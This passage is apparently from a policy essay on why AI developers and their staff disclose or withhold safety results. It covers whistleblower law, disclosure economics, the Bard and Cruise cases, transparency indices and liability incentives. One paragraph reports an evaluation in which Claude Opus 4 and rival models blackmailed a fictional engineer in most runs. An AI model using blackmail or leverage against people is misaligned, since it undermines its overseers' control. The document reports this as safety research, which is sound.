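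Outsiders learn little from a company's refusal to give details, because an honest employer and a vindictive one would both refuse. Suppose that an observer thinks a real breach and retaliation equally likely, and that a company would withhold the details in 90 per cent of real breaches and in every case of retaliation. A refusal then raises the probability of retaliation only from 50 to 53 per cent (1 divided by 1.9).

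Even proof of a breach would not show whether OpenAI investigated these three because of the breach or looked for one because of their views. People who work with outside evaluators handle sensitive information every day, so a determined investigator could probably find a mistake by most of them. It would help to compare the treatment of these three with that of employees who made similar mistakes but had not criticised the company, but only someone with access to OpenAI's records could do this.

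### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. California's general whistleblower law, for instance, bars employers from punishing employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or a manager. An engineer who reported that a company had tested a dangerous model for only three days would often have had no violation to cite.

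California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap, because a developer that breaks the law's disclosure rules now acts illegally. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a developer for hiding a serious incident, and that staff of the largest developers can also report a developer for misleading the public about its safety policy or failing to follow it. Employees need only reasonably believe that a violation occurred.

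A smaller group, called "covered employees", can also report a danger that breaks no law. The statute limits this group to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (text from FindLaw). That probably includes most safety staff, but an engineer who finds a danger while working on something else may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

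The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack largely without human oversight, or escaping human control. This part of the law does not protect a tester who fears that a chatbot will encourage 40 users to harm themselves, or that it might harm several hundred people in separate conversations.

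SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who discusses the danger only with a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR has no clear protection. The law also excludes contractors, whom frontier developers often hire to test their models.

The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform the board every quarter. Reports can then bypass some of the managers who might soften or stop them. But a report about a test that only three people ran is hardly anonymous. LawAI also points out that good faith is enough to use the channel, but an employee whose identity comes out needs "reasonable cause", a higher standard, to claim protection from retaliation.

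The rules of evidence give some help to an employee who sues. Once the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. In a dispute over confidentiality, the company therefore can't just cite a policy without explaining further. The state's own penalty is weak because it is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

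Lawyers disagree about how much an employee could recover. LawAI expects that successful whistleblowers could claim damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law does not clearly provide for compensatory and punitive damages, which will lead to more litigation. An employee would have to decide whether to report before any court has settled the question.

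Federal law gives AI employees no clear protection beyond such state laws. Senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had passed neither it nor any similar bill by February 2026, according to Inhumain's *AI Whistleblower Protection*. Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* gives August 2026 as the start date. European law could protect the retailer's tester for reporting that the chatbot leaks addresses, because the leak may breach data protection rules. A poor test result that breaks no rule would be much harder to report.

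### Whether AI company staff would report a concern

Companies can promise more than the law requires. Four AI companies told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a policy can only reassure employees who know about it and believe it.

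Many of the current and former staff of frontier developers interviewed for *Call on AI Companies* did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Others expected a report to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder, the two beliefs Morrison and Milliken described. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

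No published survey appears to show what share of AI company staff would report a safety concern. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with questions about barriers to speaking up. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) provides the nearest available figure. It surveyed more than 1,000 Americans, and 33 per cent said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting a problem at work. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it benefits from publicity about retaliation. The figure could also be higher or lower for AI researchers, who can find another job more easily than most people but may have far more money tied up in their employer's shares.

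It takes more courage for an AI employee to say that a particular model failed a particular test, and that a named executive wants to release it anyway, than to warn that AI is dangerous. Many staff do voice general fears. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading developers. In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (*'Gambling with our lives'*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). Anthropic's leaders also warn about the dangers of AI, so an employee who does the same reveals no secret and contradicts nobody.

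AIWI's survey could show how common that reluctance is, but it will probably underestimate it. Employees who are afraid to ask where to find their company's whistleblowing policy may also be afraid to open the questionnaire, even though AIWI collects no IP addresses, makes every question optional and advises people to use a private device and network.

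## Reputation and the choice to publish or withhold safety results

When a worrying test result does reach executives, they must decide whether to disclose it outside the company. Publishing a failure can put customers off, but hiding it can do more damage if a journalist or regulator finds out. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, usually in ordinary sellers, and first concluded that hiding a bad result should not work.

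### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose many retailers have tested their chatbots for safety, and their scores range evenly from 0 to 100. Publishing a score is free, nobody can fake one, and customers value each chatbot at the score they expect it to have. If only the retailers above 90 publish, customers can work out that the rest average 45. They then value a chatbot that scored 80 at only 45, so its retailer publishes too, as does every other retailer above 45. The remaining retailers now average 22.5, which gives those above 22.5 a reason to publish. This continues until only the retailer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

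Economists call this process unravelling. The idea goes back to Sanford Grossman's 1981 work and to *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), which showed that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. If the argument held for AI, California would not need to make frontier developers publish transparency reports, because a developer without one would look like the most dangerous.

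*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, including that quality has a single dimension, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Several of these assumptions do not hold for AI safety.

### What changes when publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia (1983) examined what happens when disclosure is costly. Suppose that publishing a score now costs each retailer the equivalent of 10 points. If every retailer scoring below 20 stays silent, their average score is 10, so customers value any silent retailer at 10. A retailer scoring 20 is also left with 10 if it publishes, so it does equally well either way. A retailer scoring 25 gains by publishing because it is left with 15, but one scoring 15 would be left with only 5 and does better by staying silent. A fifth of the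 retailers therefore stay silent, and customers cannot tell a silent retailer that scored 19 from one that scored 1.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Kevin Smith sets out the general rule that the cut-off score minus the cost must equal the average score of everyone below the cut-off. If scores are evenly spread, the cut-off is twice the cost. At a cost of 30, retailers scoring below 60 don't publish, and at a cost of 50 or more, nobody does.

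The cost of publishing includes the staff time to check and write up the results, whatever competitors learn from them, and any bad press. Critics often object that the model assumes the same cost for every result, when bad press falls mainly on bad results. If publishing costs 25 points for a score below 50 and 10 points for any other score, every retailer scoring below 50 stays silent, instead of only those scoring below 20.

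*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) cites a later result of Verrecchia's that sellers publish more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. A retailer that has run a short, unreliable test can therefore keep quiet with less damage to its reputation than one that has tested thoroughly.

### Silence from companies that may not have tested

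Ronald Dye (1985) found that sellers can hide bad results even when publishing is free, because buyers may not know whether a seller has any results, and a seller that has none cannot prove it. Suppose that 100 of 900 retailers have never tested their chatbots, which would have scored 50 on average. Of the 800 that have tested, the 200 with scores below 25 withhold them, and those scores average 12.5. The 300 silent retailers together average 25, and customers cannot tell which of them have tested, so they value each at 25. Customers therefore value a retailer with a score of 10 15 points higher if it withholds the score than if it publishes it.

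When more chatbots are untested, more retailers can withhold poor scores and pass as untested. If 400 of the 900 had not tested, every tested retailer with a score below 40 would stay silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common theme in the research, which is that unravelling fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence someone has and that person cannot prove a lack of it. In Dye's model, having no results is a matter of luck, but a company can also choose not to test.

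Dye's explanation fits the retailer better than it fits OpenAI. Customers don't know whether a retailer has tested its chatbot, but a frontier developer has usually promised to run tests, so outsiders assume it has results. If it publishes none, the cost of publishing is the more likely reason. Kevin Smith makes a similar distinction for financial markets, where he thinks cost is the better explanation if managers clearly have the information.

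Buyers also have to notice when a safety result is missing. According to Dranove and Jin, restaurants did not usually show customers their hygiene reports until regulations required it, and patients may keep believing that their hospital is above average without any evidence. A shopper using a chatbot to track a parcel is unlikely to look for the chatbot's safety score. A hospital buying diagnostic software has more reason to ask for one and more staff to read it.

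Companies with good results sometimes withhold them too. If a developer publishes a flattering score this year, people will expect another next year, when the score may be worse. Every company in an industry may also keep quiet about the same subject. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, which were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm because the subject put people off smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. AI developers could have a similar reason not to publish a comparison of how often their models deceive users.

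### Companies that publish bad news

Managers publish bad news more often than these models can explain. Kevin Smith suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue if the news comes out late. A company that has admitted earlier failures is also more believable when it says a new product is safe.

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows how candour can make a company look worse than its competitors. In May it reported in the Claude Opus 4 system card that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84 per cent of runs of one test. The figure made headlines, and anyone who read only those could easily have thought Claude was unusually dangerous. In June, Anthropic published a similar test of its rivals' models and found blackmail rates of about 80 per cent or higher in models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those companies had avoided the headlines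 in May because they had not published such a test. Anthropic would have been at much less of a disadvantage if every developer had published comparable results, but a company cannot bring that about by publishing only its own.

A dangerous result can also advertise a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model while helping defenders repair them. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman is a competitor, but some safety problems do make a model more impressive. A model that can break into computers sounds powerful, while a chatbot that leaks addresses sounds broken, so a company worried about its image has more reason to publish the first result.

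### Warnings that spur a rival

Competitors can take a warning that makes a model sound powerful as a sign that its developer may be ahead. Ding models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would harm the whole industry. A rival also learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive. But the rival may also infer that the publishing laboratory has made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. In the model, advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they lose more when a rival chases them.

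Suppose that 1,000 laboratories hold such evidence and that 600 of them are advanced. Each laboratory loses between 0 and 10 by preparing a warning and gains 2 by publishing it. If the rival speeds up in response, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. The rival gains from speeding up only if more than half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories.

If the rival never responded, a fifth of each group would publish, producing 120 warnings from advanced laboratories and 80 from the others, so the rival would gain by speeding up. If it always responded, no advanced laboratory would publish, and the rival would gain nothing by speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Each group then publishes 60 warnings, and the rival speeds up 60 times.

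If a government subsidy raises the benefit of a warning from 2 to 3, each group publishes 90 warnings, making 180 in total, and the rival speeds up after three-quarters of them, or 135 times. An official who studied the warnings would find 50 per cent more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, but could miss that accelerations had more than doubled.

Publishing dangers can still be better than keeping them secret. Ding shows that if a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent a shared accident, its warnings reduce the overall risk, even after the rival responds. The laboratory itself bears the harms of publishing, so it publishes only when it expects the protection to outweigh the added danger. This may not hold under a large subsidy, because laboratories may then publish for the money. A confidential channel to defenders would let advanced laboratories warn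 them with less risk of provoking a chase.

It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but Ding points out that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published some of the model's test scores, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning. There is better evidence that developers react to news of progress in general. For example, OpenAI has reported that it began work on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

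### Google's chatbot before and after ChatGPT

Reputation affects both whether a company releases a system and what it publishes about it. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of LaMDA's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to let the public try it. Executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

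At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of research, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more cautiously, according to CNBC. People relied on Google for correct answers, and chatbots often made things up.

Weeks later, Google's attitude had changed. In January 2023, the New York Times reported on a company presentation in which Google described a need to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and a faster route through its fairness reviews. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

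Google opened Bard to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested it before the launch had criticised it harshly, and that one had called it "a pathological liar". Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, the head of Google's AI governance team, had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

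In the winter of 2022, Google's reputation seemed to require something different, though LaMDA had not become much safer. Before ChatGPT, a chatbot that invented facts would have embarrassed Google, and few people knew what they were missing, so fear for its reputation encouraged Google to wait. After ChatGPT, Google also looked slow, and OpenAI had shown that the public would forgive many errors, so the same fear gave Google a reason to launch.

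Dean's explanation may be incomplete. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could have reduced that income. An executive would rather tell disappointed staff that the company was being responsible than that it was protecting its advertising. Google's later rush to release a chatbot does not show which concern had held it back, because ChatGPT threatened both its income and its image.

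### Late and missing system cards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and other developers signed voluntary commitments to be open about how they manage the risks of their frontier models. In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released important models without a system card.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. Critics complained that the six-page card contained little about those tests. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cites the delay as an example of a wider fall in openness.

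OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was "not a frontier model". It reasoned that GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3 and introduced no new ways of using AI. A month later, OpenAI published a web page with safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and described it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could not use OpenAI's explanation. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing card publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

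Google relied on its definition of "experimental" and OpenAI on its definition of "frontier". A company that decides for itself which models fit such terms can keep a promise about system cards and still release a model to the public without one. OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested is less likely to have new dangerous capabilities. But a weaker model can still give harmful advice, and a business that builds a product on it needs to know how often it does so. Google's argument is harder to accept, because a fault affects users in the same way whatever the company calls the release.

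Under the unravelling argument, Hendrycks's answer should have made matters worse for xAI. He said that the tests had taken place, which ruled out the innocent explanation that xAI had nothing to publish, so customers should have suspected bad results. No published figures appear to show that customers left. Most users probably did not know the card was missing, and those who did could still attribute the delay to haste.

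The companies later published more promptly. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google and xAI released model cards with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 that November. Public criticism may have contributed, but so may the new legal duties approaching in Europe and California. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, publishing late may break the law, so an on-time card is weak evidence that a developer cares about its reputation.

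Disclosure is still patchy outside frontier AI. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents of 14 widely used image and video generators for child safety information. Several popular ones, including Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma, had no public model card. Of those with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and sexual abuse material. According to the paper, companies may still have safeguards they do not document.

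### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

By the morning after the crash, Cruise's managers knew that their car had dragged a pedestrian. They met several government agencies that day, planning to play the video of the crash and let officials see what had happened. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The company also told journalists, correctly, that another driver had caused the collision, but left out that its own car had then dragged the pedestrian.

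Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and published its report in January 2024. It found that Cruise's leaders had been "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the collision. It also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October, so Cruise did not omit it out of ignorance.

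The lawyers Cruise hired did not find that it had set out to deceive regulators. This conclusion should be treated with some caution because their client stood to benefit from it. Their criticism of Cruise's leaders is more convincing because it went against their client's interests, and it rests partly on messages that employees wrote at the time. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report left out that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian.

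The penalties for the reporting failures were small, about $2.1 million in total. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 under its agreement with the prosecutors. The loss of trust cost much more. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

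Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the dragging at once, since the crash revealed a serious software fault. General Motors also had commercial reasons to leave an expensive and competitive market. But omitting the dragging gave regulators a second reason to act and made Cruise's later assurances harder to believe. Its managers had tried to protect the company from an unfair story about the collision, but the omission led to a more damaging and largely accurate story about concealment.

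### How open AI developers are

The best attempt to measure openness across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that has scored developers since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and labour used to build a model, 30 the model itself, including its risks, and 36 how people use it after release.

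The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did so, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. Each company could then contest its score or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

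The 17-point drop overstates how much companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49. Scores also depended on how the team gathered information. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, and Anthropic wrote its own in 2024 but not in 2025.

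Wan and colleagues found that some companies withheld information in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024, such as the amount of data used to build AI21 Labs' model and the name of OpenAI's computing provider. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years and rose for IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses.

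Much of the Index has little to do with safety, since a company can lose points for keeping its water use or organisation chart private, but the indicators on testing are more relevant here. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that good capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks may help an injured customer to sue.

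Companies gave other reasons for withholding information. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, such as the risk that details of its computing power could reveal trade secrets or help attackers reverse-engineer its models. These are plausible reasons to withhold details of a model's design, but less so to withhold the share of harmful requests it refuses. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google disclosed how they protect their models from theft, which suggests that a company can describe its security in general terms without weakening it.

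Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open:

| Main customers | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68 |
| Businesses and consumers | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 |

This pattern fits the theory of disclosure, which depends on buyers noticing when a seller withholds information and holding it against the seller. A bank that builds a product on IBM's model takes on some of the model's risks, so its lawyers may ask about training data and test results before they sign, while someone generating a picture for personal use has no such reason to ask. But the first group has only four companies, and Amazon scored 39, below the average for all 13. Smaller developers may also publish more because they need to win trust that Google already has.

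Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored from 31 to 46, in the middle of the ranking. Fear of embarrassment may explain this. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a public ranking can embarrass a company into avoiding last place without making it open, although xAI and Midjourney do not seem to mind even last place.

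The Index discloses that the Stanford centres hosting it have partnerships with Google and with IBM, which ranked first. It says these ties did not affect the scoring, and the team publishes each company's report, so outsiders can check IBM's points. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate publication, repeats the 2025 finding and adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI.

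### Whether honesty costs trust

Experiments give some support to managers who expect candour to damage their reputation. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on disclosing the use of AI at work. Participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds, among others, and consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference.

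Schilke and Reimann explain the effect by legitimacy, meaning people's sense that someone is doing a job properly. A student may feel that a professor who marks essays with AI is not really doing the marking. This explanation does not carry over easily to safety results. The retailer's customers already know they are talking to a machine, and they would learn from a published test how well it works. A good result might increase their trust, which disclosing AI use alone did not do in these experiments. The participants were also judging people and organisations they had no history with, while a developer publishes system cards year after year and can build a reputation for honesty.

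For a company with a bad result, a more useful finding is that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. Suppose a retailer would lose 10 points of customers' trust by admitting a fault in its chatbot, and 25 points if someone else exposed it. Keeping quiet would then lose less trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below 40 per cent. Customers will soon notice if the chatbot misquotes refund terms, so the retailer might as well admit it. If the chatbot offers smaller vouchers to people with foreign names, the fault is harder to notice because each customer sees only one offer. A retailer that thinks only of its reputation will probably keep quiet about it.

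## Legal liability and the incentive not to test

A retailer that keeps a bad test result private may still have to reveal it in court. In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand a company's relevant internal documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. If the retailer has a spreadsheet showing that its chatbot offers smaller vouchers to people with foreign names, a customer who sues for discrimination could demand it. European courts have usually ordered much less disclosure. From 9 December 2026, however, new EU rules on product liability will let them order software makers to hand over evidence in cases of injury or damaged property.

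A test result can show that a fault existed, that the company knew about it, and when. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which many American states allow on top of compensation when a company knowingly disregarded a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeal court decided in 1981, the evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million.

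A good safety test result can help a company in court by showing that it took care, but managers have to decide whether to run the test before they know the result. Skipping it because they fear what it would reveal is deliberate ignorance. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company skipped a test for this reason or for lack of money, because either way there are no results to examine.

### When ignorance is cheaper

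Suppose an AI product has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. A test costs $0.2 million and would certainly find the fault, and a repair costs $3 million. If nobody finds the fault before release, it has a 25 per cent chance of costing the company $20 million in damages and lost business. Without a test, the company expects to lose $1 million (0.2 × 0.25 × 20). With a test, it expects to pay $0.8 million (0.2 + 0.2 × 3), so it tests.

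Now suppose the company must publish any bad result, which costs it another $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers even after the repair. Testing then costs $1.2 million on average (0.2 + 0.2 × 5), and the company stops testing. An expected penalty of $0.5 million for not testing, such as a 10 per cent chance of a $5 million fine, would make testing cheaper again.

| Rule | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Cheaper choice |
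|---|---|---|---|
| Results can stay private | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | Test |
| Bad results must be published | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Do not test |
| Bad results must be published, and not testing carries a penalty | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | Test |

In this example, the company will not run the tests if the publication cost is above $1 million. Customers may lose far more than the company saves. If an undetected fault always does $20 million of harm, but the company pays for it in only one case in four, customers of an untested product suffer $4 million of harm on average and recover $1 million, while the company saves $0.2 million by not testing.

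Ignorance is more tempting when a fault is expensive to repair. Suppose that results stay private again but the repair costs $8 million. Like the retailer facing a late repair before Christmas, the company would rather leave the fault in place, here at an expected loss of $5 million. Testing costs $1.2 million on average, against $1 million for not testing. If proof that the company knew about the fault would raise the damages from $20 million to $60 million, repairing a known fault would be cheaper than leaving it, and the average cost of testing would rise to $1.8 million. The penalty of $0.5 million would be enough to make the company test in the first case but not in the second. Heavy punishment for ignoring a known fault therefore discourages companies from testing, although it makes them more likely to repair the faults they find.

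The incentive not to test matters for language models because engineers often cannot remove a bad tendency completely. They can fix a chatbot's misquoted refund deadline in an afternoon, but a model that sometimes encourages despair in long conversations may need months of further training. If a test reveals such a problem, the company must either pay for that training or give an awkward explanation for not doing it.

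### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The theory of voluntary disclosure, in which buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding something, mostly takes the seller's information as given. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, asked what happens when the seller first decides whether to test. They found, paradoxically, that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory.

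Testing is free in their model, and the seller cannot fake a result. Buyers do not see whether the seller has tested, but they draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The seller earns $6 million if buyers know it is safe, nothing if they know it is dangerous, and $4 million if they know nobody has tested it.

If disclosure is voluntary, the seller has an incentive to test because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers expect this and treat silence as a bad result, so the seller earns $6 million if it can publish a good result and nothing otherwise, an average of $3 million if it tests. If disclosure is mandatory and the seller obeys the law, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay $4 million, the price of an untested product. The seller would still average $3 million by testing, so it earns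 more by not testing.

A disclosure duty does not always discourage testing. If an untested product earned only $2 million, the seller would test under either rule. But the danger is realistic, and Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose everything it found.

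*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the idea to products that may injure people. In its model, each company does not initially know its product's risk but can learn it at a cost that varies by company. Customers know neither the risk nor whether the company has tested.

Suppose that half of all products are safe and half are dangerous, and that a company earns $25 million if customers know its product is safe, $1 million if they know it is dangerous and $9 million if they know it is untested. Under mandatory disclosure, a company earns $13 million on average if it tests and $9 million if it doesn't, so a test is worth up to $4 million. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that stays silent earns only $6.25 million, because customers suspect some silent companies of hiding bad results. A company that tests earns $25 million if its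 product is safe and $6.25 million if it is dangerous and the company stays silent. That averages about $15.6 million, so a test is worth up to $9.4 million.

More companies therefore test when they may hide the results. Suppose 17 companies in 100 can test for less than $4 million, and 40 can for less than $9.4 million. Under mandatory disclosure, 17 companies test and customers learn the results for all 17 products, roughly half of them dangerous. Under voluntary disclosure, 40 companies test, customers learn that 20 products are safe, and companies keep 20 known dangers secret. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, depending on how much customers gain from learning about more safe products and how much harm the undisclosed dangers cause.

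The effect also depends on who pays for injuries. Under negligence rules, a company is liable only if it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell find that the results stay essentially the same under these rules, because a careful company escapes liability and customers bear the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. Customers who can count on full compensation no longer need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system can't count on compensation, because that person will probably never learn that there was anything to claim.

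In both models, a test only informs buyers and does not lead to a repair, which is the main reason an engineer would run a test. The company in the earlier example could repair what it found, so it had a reason to test that these models leave out. The models may therefore exaggerate how easily a disclosure duty deters companies from testing. Assumptions about bargaining power also matter. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that voluntary disclosure often leads to more investigation than is worthwhile if the party that investigates has all the bargaining power.

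*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models an agency that looks for hidden test results and fines companies that have them. In this model, more inspections and larger fines reduce hiding but also reduce testing. When an inspection finds nothing, the public becomes more confident in a company that has disclosed nothing, so the company has less reason to test. Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may tolerate some hiding.

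Polinsky and Shavell note that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, since companies could then no longer avoid the duty to disclose by not testing. New York City tried to require both testing and disclosure.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

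The audit calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.72 (36 per cent divided by 50 per cent). American employers pay close attention to a ratio of 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in discrimination law under which a lower ratio suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

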